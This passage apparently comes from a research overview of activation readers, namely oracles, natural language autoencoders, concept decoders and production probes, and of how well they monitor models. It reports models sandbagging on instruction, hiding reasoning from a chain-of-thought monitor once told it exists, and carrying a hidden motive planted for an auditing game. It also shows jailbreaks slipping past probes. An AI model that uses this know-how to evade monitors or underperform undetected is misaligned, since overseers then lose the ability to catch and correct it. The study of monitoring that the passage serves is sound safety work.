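The researchers also changed the oracle's training. A language model split Qwen's written reasoning into an earlier and a later part, then wrote questions about the later part that would be hard to answer from the earlier text. The oracle had to answer them from the activations of the earlier part. To measure progress, the researchers built AObench, eleven tasks covering vagueness, invented details, secret words and other known difficulties. In one task, they give the oracle identical tokens from different contexts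 and check whether its answers differ, much like the test with neutral phrases.

The full set of changes raised the average AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is the score expected by chance. The new questions gave the largest single gain. The score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* still describes hallucinations as frequent. It also warns that its language-model judges were unreliable on open-ended answers.

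In a comparison reported in a footnote, the researchers trained a model on the same questions as the oracle but gave it all the preceding text instead of activations. It performed similarly to the oracle. This result could matter more than any of the gains above, but the researchers ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and don't regard it as strong evidence.

The text-only model is a hard baseline to beat because it is a copy of the subject model and can compute the same activations as it reads. If the result held on every task, someone who only wanted to monitor a model's behaviour could train a copy to read the transcript and do just as well. Oracles could still help find which activations contain a piece of information, or compare two models.

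### Checking descriptions one claim at a time

Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) have a partial built-in test, because a second model has to reconstruct the activation from the description. A high reconstruction score means that the description contains information about the activation. But the score covers the whole description, so a reader can't use it to decide which individual claims to believe.

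Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested the claims separately. The audit used a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and ordinary web text. For each description, Dingeto measured how close the reconstruction was to the real activation, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

r = (cos(reconstruction, activation) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average similarity between mismatched reconstructions and activations. Dingeto then replaced only one claim with a false alternative and measured the drop in *r*. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and the original similarity is 0.92, so *r* is 0.84. If changing "a court in Ohio" to "a court in Texas" lowers the similarity to 0.91, *r* falls to 0.82. This drop of 0.02 is below a threshold of 0.05, so the reconstruction doesn't depend on Ohio.

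Only 2.1% of the 1,517 specific claims passed that threshold, although the descriptions had an *r* of 0.84. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

The other 98% of claims may still be true, because a true claim can fail the test if the reconstructor ignores it or if other words in the description convey the same thing. Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound, because a related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the claim test missed true dependence at the same rate, the real share would be around 7.5%. The two tests work differently, so 7.5% is only a rough guide, but it suggests that low sensitivity doesn't explain most of the failures.

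The reconstruction score seems to depend mainly on the gist of a description. It held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. Similarly, probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general topic. Many details may not have been in the activation, but the NLA wrote some of them anyway.

Dingeto found a different problem in small artificial settings, where templates generated the text and the right description was always known. The two halves of the NLA developed private codes, which are false wording that the reconstructor relied on. For instance, the word "mirror" might appear in descriptions whenever the activation had some unrelated property, and the reconstructor would learn to treat "mirror" as a sign of that property. A reconstructor trained separately depended much less on the false wording but still depended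 on the true claims.

Codes of this kind appeared in all five standard training runs. The evidence for them is weaker in large NLAs, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions still worked after paraphrasing and translation. Invented details are a bigger concern in those systems.

### Useful descriptions full of invented details

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One language model received only an NLA's description and had to pick the source text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another compared each claim in the description with the source text and labelled it supported, contradicted or unsupported.

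| Subject model | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One example shows how a description can be both useful and inaccurate. The source text explains that Jonn Hart is a stage name and gives the singer's real name. The description correctly conveys that the text is revealing someone's real name, which is a good clue to what comes next. But the names it gives, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, are all wrong.

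A description may also identify only the topic of a text. To test this, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give opposite answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how likely a reader model was to answer correctly when given the right description, and divided that by the probability when it was given the other text's description. During training, the typical ratio rose from about 2 or 3 to between 3 and 11, depending on the model. So the descriptions contained information specific to each text, even though most of their claims lacked support.

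The percentages in the table overstate confabulation by an unknown amount, because the judge checked claims only against the text. If an NLA correctly reported that a model suspected a test, and nothing in the text suggested one, the judge would mark the claim as unsupported. Claims like this, which go beyond the text, are what make a decoder useful. However, the judge's method doesn't explain the three wrong names for one singer.

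When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three models, confabulation and writing errors rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of confabulation stayed steady. The correlations in the newer study are high (0.78 to 0.96), but they don't show that better reconstruction causes more confabulation, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

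Lek and colleagues also cite a July 2026 study in which two researchers started training one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After reinforcement learning, the two NLAs reached almost the same reconstruction score, explaining 70% and 68% of the variance. But Claude judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, and only 0.7% of the second's. Even the first NLA had become less accurate, since 21% of its claims were plausible before reinforcement learning.

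Reinforcement learning did remove some nonsense. The researchers ended every starting summary with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed, and the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of training. Because it was the same in every summary, it couldn't help identify an activation, but a false statement that varies with the text may. The false summaries also usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and a third NLA, trained only on the part about those words, explained 67% of the variance. A few accurate words may therefore account for most of the score.

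These NLAs were small and trained on little data. In Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 24% of claims about details. A theme that appears in many descriptions is therefore more trustworthy than a name or number that appears in one.

Part of the problem may be that the reconstructor outputs a single best guess. If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the description "horizontal" rules out two directions. But left and right average to zero, so the best single guess has the same expected error as before, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful description.

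Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" is enough for the reconstructor to pick right, so the verbalizer is rewarded for using it. On the three models, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, with similar usefulness.

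### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even a description with no invented facts could be wrong about what an activation does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of a state described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of this description identifies the activation, and the second explains its role. The reconstructor may not need the explanation, so deleting it or replacing it with a false one, such as the model estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score.

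According to the paper, Anthropic's evidence doesn't cover this case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions and found that true ones mattered more to the reconstruction than false ones, but all of those claims were about the input text rather than the model's reasoning.

This argument means that the reconstruction score can't confirm an explanation, not that NLA explanations are usually wrong. To test an explanation, researchers could edit that part of the description and steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as they did with the rabbit rhyme. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score isn't evidence for or against that explanation. If it does, researchers can check whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

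The result of an intervention can still have more than one interpretation. Steering Claude towards or away from awareness of being tested moved the NLA's measure as expected, but according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a state that represented only how artificial the prompt looked would have moved the same way. The experiment is therefore evidence that some state distinguishes tests from real use, but not that Claude believes it is being tested.

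### Can a list of concepts confirm a decoder's answer?

A person can inspect the concepts that a Predictive Concept Decoder's answer came from. When Huang and colleagues asked their decoder about Llama's refusals, it cited legal liability about half the time, and a concept related to legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases.

The agreement has some value because the encoder selected the concepts without access to the question, so the question can't have biased it toward a legal theme. A separate process also generated the description of the concept, using other texts.

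But agreement isn't enough, because the legal concept was active in 96% of cases, while the decoder mentioned liability in only about half of its answers. The concept must often have been active when the decoder gave some other answer, so a researcher can't use its presence to decide which answers to believe. The two pieces of evidence also aren't fully independent, because the decoder works from the encoder's list. If that list gives a legal theme too much weight, the decoder's answer may do the same.

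The evidence is also correlational. Requests for bombs or fake money concern crimes, so a legal concept could be active whenever Llama reads one, with no effect on whether it refuses. A simple first check would be to jailbreak Llama into complying with the same requests. If the legal concept is just as active when Llama complies, it probably isn't what makes Llama refuse.

A stronger test would suppress the concept inside Llama and check whether refusals fall more than they do when another, equally active concept is suppressed. Deleting the concept from the decoder's list would be easier, but would show only what the decoder's answer depends on. Huang and colleagues could cite an intervention on Llama itself for its mistake about 9.11 and 9.9, but none for its refusals.

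Even a fall in refusals wouldn't prove that Llama was worried about liability. The concept's description is broad enough to cover the idea that an act is illegal, and a model can refuse to help with a crime without worrying about legal consequences for itself or its developer.

### Controls for a claim about a confused model

The failures described above suggest a set of controls. Each one tests a different reason why a decoder might look better than it is:

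| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Give a strong language model the same text and question. Also train a copy of the decoder on text instead of activations. | The answer was available from the text. |
| Give the decoder no activations, or activations from an unrelated conversation. | The decoder guessed from the question. |
| Compare identical tokens from different contexts. | The decoder only recovered nearby words. |
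| Use facts on which the decoder's own model and the subject model disagree. | The decoder reported its own knowledge. |
| Include failed jailbreaks, ignored hints and honest answers. | The decoder gives the same answer whatever the model does. |
| Choose the question and the cut-off on separate data, then sample several answers. | The result depended on a lucky wording or sample. |
| Check specific claims one at a time. | Only the gist was right. |
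| Change the state inside the model and compare the effect with that of a random change of equal size. | The state was present but didn't affect behaviour. |

The controls needed depend on the claim. Claiming that a decoder can predict when a jailbreak will work requires the text-only comparison and the failed jailbreaks, which Huang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment lacked. It doesn't require an intervention, because a prediction can be useful without explaining anything. A causal claim, such as that a model complied because it took the request to be fiction, does require one, however well the decoder predicts.

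If a decoder fails a control by giving the same answer for identical tokens in two contexts, a probe can help show whether the activations differed in the relevant way. Probes can also check individual claims if the information is easy enough to read from the activations. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a very small open model, to keep certain words readable in its activations. A probe then ranked an NLA's true claims about those words above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without the extra training. This method only works for information that developers choose in advance, and they have to modify the subject model.

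A decoder's answer is hardest to check when nobody has an independent record of the truth. Researchers can plant a secret word in a model and mark the decoder's answer right or wrong, but they have no answer key for a deployed model suspected of hiding a goal. An auditor can still use the decoder's account to make predictions, such as how the model would act if it appeared that nobody was watching, and test them. The account remains a hypothesis until some of those predictions prove more accurate than those of a reader who sees only the text.

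## What can a monitor built on activations be trusted to do?

An unconfirmed reading can be useful as long as acting on a wrong one does little harm. By late 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all built activation probes into systems that screen live traffic, mostly to decide which conversations need a closer look. Anthropic also uses decoders to find leads when it audits a model. The published results support both uses, but they don't support letting a probe block users on its own or treating a clean decoder reading as proof that a model is safe.

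### Three uses and the errors they can bear

| Use | What a reading leads to | Errors it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Watching live traffic | The system blocks an answer or sends it to a slower check | Very few false alarms if it blocks, but several per hundred requests if it only sends them on |
| Auditing a model before release | A researcher looks for other evidence | Many false leads, but a miss could let a dangerous model through |
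| Investigating an incident | A researcher tests a possible cause | Many false leads, and a miss mainly costs time |

How many misses are acceptable in a live monitor depends on the harm. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety testing of its latest flagship model, OpenAI expects that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, so it is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer of defence. If a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each request, and its misses are independent, ten requests will all get through only about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). But the misses probably won't be independent, because someone who finds a wording that the monitor misses can use it again. For other harms, such as an agent deleting a company's database, a single miss is enough.

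### Rare attacks and common false alarms

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are jailbreaks. A monitor catches 50% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests:

true alarms = 100 × 0.50 = 50

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

precision = 50 / (50 + 9,999) ≈ 0.5%

Only about one alarm in 200 is real. If the monitor caught every jailbreak, its precision would rise only to 1%, because there would still be about 100 false alarms for every real one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 33%, even if the monitor still missed half the jailbreaks.

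The same monitor is more useful as part of a larger system. Suppose a slower checker catches 90% of the jailbreaks it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests:

| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 50 | 9,999 | 0.5% |
| Monitor, then checker | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Looser monitor (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%), then checker | 81 | 500 | 14% |
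| Two monitors with independent errors, both of which must flag | 25 | 100 | 20% |

With the original monitor as a filter, the checker reviews about 10,000 requests instead of a million, but it never receives the 50 jailbreaks that the monitor missed. The looser monitor passes on about 50,000 requests, and the system catches nearly twice as many jailbreaks. A first filter should therefore usually err toward flagging too many requests.

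The last row depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If both react to the word "bomb", they will flag the same crime novels, and requiring both to agree will remove few false alarms. An activation reader can therefore be useful alongside a text classifier even if it is less accurate, as long as it makes mistakes on different requests.

An investigator starts with much better odds than a monitor on live traffic. Suppose an incident has 20 possible causes, only one of them right, and a decoder flags the right cause 50% of the time and each wrong one 1% of the time. On average it produces 0.5 true leads and 0.19 false ones, so about 72% of its leads are correct, compared with 0.5% of its flags on live traffic at the same error rates.

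### Probes on live traffic

Anthropic's first system of this kind used only text classifiers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it raised the refusal rate on a sample of Claude conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put a linear probe in front of a text classifier to reduce both.

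The probe reads activations from every layer while the model writes its answer. It averages its score over recent tokens, so one odd token doesn't set off an alarm. When the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation and scores it too. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight.

The researchers tried this on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which scores real conversations without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the text classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. They also paid people to find jailbreaks that would extract detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

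| System | Compute (earlier system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of text classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One text classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

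The probe system saves a lot of compute. The evidence that it protects better is much weaker, because testers would have found between one and two weaknesses in 198,000 attempts even at the third-row system's rate. The probe system also refused slightly more traffic than either of the two systems above it.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in every million requests. If 100 of those million requests were jailbreaks, as in the illustration, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes.

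Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe and a text classifier make different errors, which makes them worth combining. On about 7,000 exchanges from jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than either alone. However, the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

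The probe can do this job well by recovering only what the conversation is about, without finding anything hidden. It learned from labels for whether an exchange is harmful, and in the main analysis a text classifier supplied those labels. Text inversion undermines the claim that a decoder reveals a model's hidden state, but it is not a problem for a filter meant to recognise dangerous text with little compute.

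Google DeepMind's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks, and they read only the prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their findings informed the probes now running in Google's Gemini products. They compared a simple linear probe, a more complex probe that they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the same text:

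| Test | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: attacks with known jailbreaks added | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
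| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. If 100 tokens out of 900,000 contain the attack, they make up about 0.01% of the average. The selected probe instead scores every run of ten tokens and takes the highest score. It was trained only on short prompts, so its better performance on long ones came from its design.

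The attacks in the last row are the closest to the dream framing in the Transluce experiment, since both hide a request inside a story. The selected probe missed twice as many of these attacks as the language model that read the text. The probe's 0.7% false-alarm rate would also mean 7,000 false alarms in a million ordinary coding requests, which is far too many for a system that blocks users.

But running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language model. When Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. Their error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a developer with different priorities might choose a different probe.

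A middle option between a probe and a full language-model check is to give the model a description of the monitoring task and then probe the resulting activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this approach if the developer has the extra compute. The approach needed less training data and generalised well.

OpenAI first added activation classifiers to two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. It says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but also cause some inconvenience for harmless users. That figure covers all the safeguards together, so the activation classifiers' contribution is unknown.

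For Astra, the classifiers run in higher-risk settings while the model writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user, runs a separate check, and then either blocks the answer or continues. A false alarm usually causes a short delay, so false alarms can be much more frequent than in a system that refuses outright.

### Decoders in audits and investigations

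Decoders take far more compute to run than probes. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its research on these decoders, reports that an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. An NLA that described each token of a 10,000-token transcript in 300 tokens would write three million tokens. Anthropic considers this much output impractical for long transcripts and for large-scale monitoring during training.

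An audit can be more selective than a monitor. Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. Among other things, the NLAs suggested that the models suspected they were being tested when they hadn't said so.

The best measure of how much an NLA helps comes from an auditing game that Anthropic had also used in earlier research. The game involves the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly tries to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. This motive is behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor had to name the motive without access to the training data that had created it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

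That is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, on a model that somebody had deliberately given a motive to find. Repeating the audit might help. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, at least one of ten would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%

However, the attempts share a decoder and a subject model, so they aren't fully independent. The auditor would also have to recognise the one correct answer among ten, and on a real model nobody could confirm which answer was correct. A negative audit result is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

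Because NLA descriptions can be wrong, Anthropic looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm those themes by other methods. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar rule that treats consistent mentions of a concept at several positions as solid evidence. The rule protects against random inventions, but less so against a false association the decoder has learned, because the decoder could repeat that mistake at every position.

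Investigations require the least from a decoder, because the researchers already know that something went wrong. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, researchers only needed the decoder's descriptions to help them decide where to look. They then confirmed the cause from mistranslated training examples, so the decoder was useful even if its other descriptions were wrong.

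### When a model writes down less of its reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is much easier to monitor than activations because anyone can read it. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there.

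According to OpenAI's system card, when users asked for a particular style of reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Astra also wrote shorter chains, and more of them were empty or nearly empty.

Astra can also do more than Sol without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve half the time under this condition. This measure, called a time horizon, was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

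Less informative reasoning doesn't matter much when a monitor can tell from the model's actions what it is doing. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack at first, but caught substantially fewer once the researchers mentioned to Astra that such a monitor existed. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

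Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to catch because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. OpenAI told both models to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers but nearly 100% of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which read the full transcript, caught almost none from either model.

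These models were following instructions, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra complies with restrictions more reliably than Sol does. But the results show that a monitor couldn't be relied on to catch Astra if it started sandbagging.

An activation reader could help most with detecting sandbagging. When Mallen and colleagues trained models to give systematically wrong answers, linear probes could often still recover the right ones. Researchers could try the same on a model they suspect of sandbagging. If it answers B while its activations point to C, the correct answer, it may be sandbagging. If the activations don't favour C either, it probably can't answer the question. Researchers would also need to measure how often answers and activations disagree on tests where the model has no reason to do badly, because models sometimes make unintentional mistakes on questions they could answer.

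Such a probe wouldn't show why the model gave the wrong answer. A decoder might produce an explanation, but the explanation could be made up. A single activation also covers only one moment, while a chain of thought can lay out a whole plan.

The activation classifiers already running on Astra screen for harmful biological, chemical and cyber content, so they don't fill this gap. OpenAI uses a separate system to monitor for misconduct by the model itself, which reads the chain of thought, the actions and the conversation. It names activation monitoring only as one of the alternatives it is investigating.

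Severe misconduct is also so rare that a monitor's detection rate is hard to measure. OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) at the second-highest severity level and none at the highest, which has only ever appeared as a false alarm or in artificial tests. Finding no cases in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 3 / 54,218, or about 55 in a million, even if the monitor misses nothing, and with twice that rate if it misses half.

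Outside evaluators would find an activation monitor even harder to check, because they would need more cooperation from the developer to get activations than to get a chain of thought. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so on some measures it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

The problem may grow if companies adopt designs that let models do more of their reasoning outside the text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI is confident that this isn't why Astra controls its reasoning better. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than that other companies might follow its example and build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

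### Keeping a monitor working when the model changes

Developers update their models often, and an update can change how a model represents a property without removing it. Dingeto tested this on small models by leaving probes unchanged while training continued. Within 1,500 training steps, the probes had fallen to near chance. The information was still there, and Dingeto could restore the probes with an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a fixed vector:

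h_old ≈ A · h_new + c

To fit A and c, a researcher runs the same texts through the old and new versions and compares the activations. Nobody needs to label the texts again. The old probe, with weights *w* and offset *b*, then scores the translated activation:

score = w · (A · h_new + c) + b

For example, suppose a probe scores how harmful a text is by reading the first of the two numbers in its activation. A harmful text has the activation (3, 1) and a harmless one (1, 3), so the probe scores the harmful text higher. Further training swaps the two numbers and doubles them, giving (2, 6) and (6, 2), so the probe now scores the harmless text higher. A map that swaps the numbers back and halves them restores the original scores.

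This repair worked in all nine cases Dingeto tried. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the loss, so the training had also stretched the activations. Dingeto cites a 2026 study by Duan that found the same drift and remedy in models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The figure of 1,500 steps doesn't apply to all fine-tuning. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a few hundred examples, the harmfulness scores they measured hardly changed, and Natural Language Autoencoders lost little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned models. Light fine-tuning probably changes a model's representations less than the longer training in Dingeto's experiment. OpenAI takes the cautious approach of training and tuning its activation classifiers separately for each model.

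Realignment also can't restore information the model no longer represents. If the update introduced a new kind of misconduct, a map fitted on ordinary texts may be no use for detecting it. A developer would still need to test the repaired probe on fresh attacks and reset its threshold on harmless traffic, because a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would double the work for the next stage.

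Dingeto's method of training a model to keep chosen information readable is also meant to prevent this drift. On Pythia-160M, doing this for 64 words had no measurable effect on how well the model predicted text. Nobody has reported trying it on a model large enough to deploy.

### How far to rely on activation readers

The companies that run activation monitors make most of the practical case for them. Cunningham and colleagues value probes because they take almost no compute and make different mistakes from text classifiers. Kramár and colleagues recommend pairing a probe with a language model for similar reasons. Anthropic argues that decoders can reveal things a model represents but doesn't mention.

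A more general argument, which Astra makes more pressing, is that a model must compute activations to produce an answer, even when it leaves its reasoning out of the text. If models come to do more work without writing it down, the activations may be the only record of that work. OpenAI appears to accept part of this argument, because it says monitorability could come from activation monitoring instead of the chain of thought.

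Many of the objections come from the same researchers. Monitors can fail when someone optimises inputs or models against them. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Dingeto warns against treating an NLA's reconstruction score as evidence that its claims are true. OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer.

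Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, wants to preserve models' written reasoning instead. According to Fortune, he urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable. A company could do this and also monitor activations, but it would have less incentive to keep reasoning readable if it expected activation readers to replace it.

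There is little evidence so far that activation monitors can replace monitoring of the chain of thought. The successful probes recognise dangerous topics that a text classifier could also recognise, though the classifier would cost more to run. To replace the chain of thought, an activation monitor would have to catch misconduct, such as sandbagging, that a monitor reading the whole transcript misses. It would also need to raise few false alarms and keep working after the model's next update.
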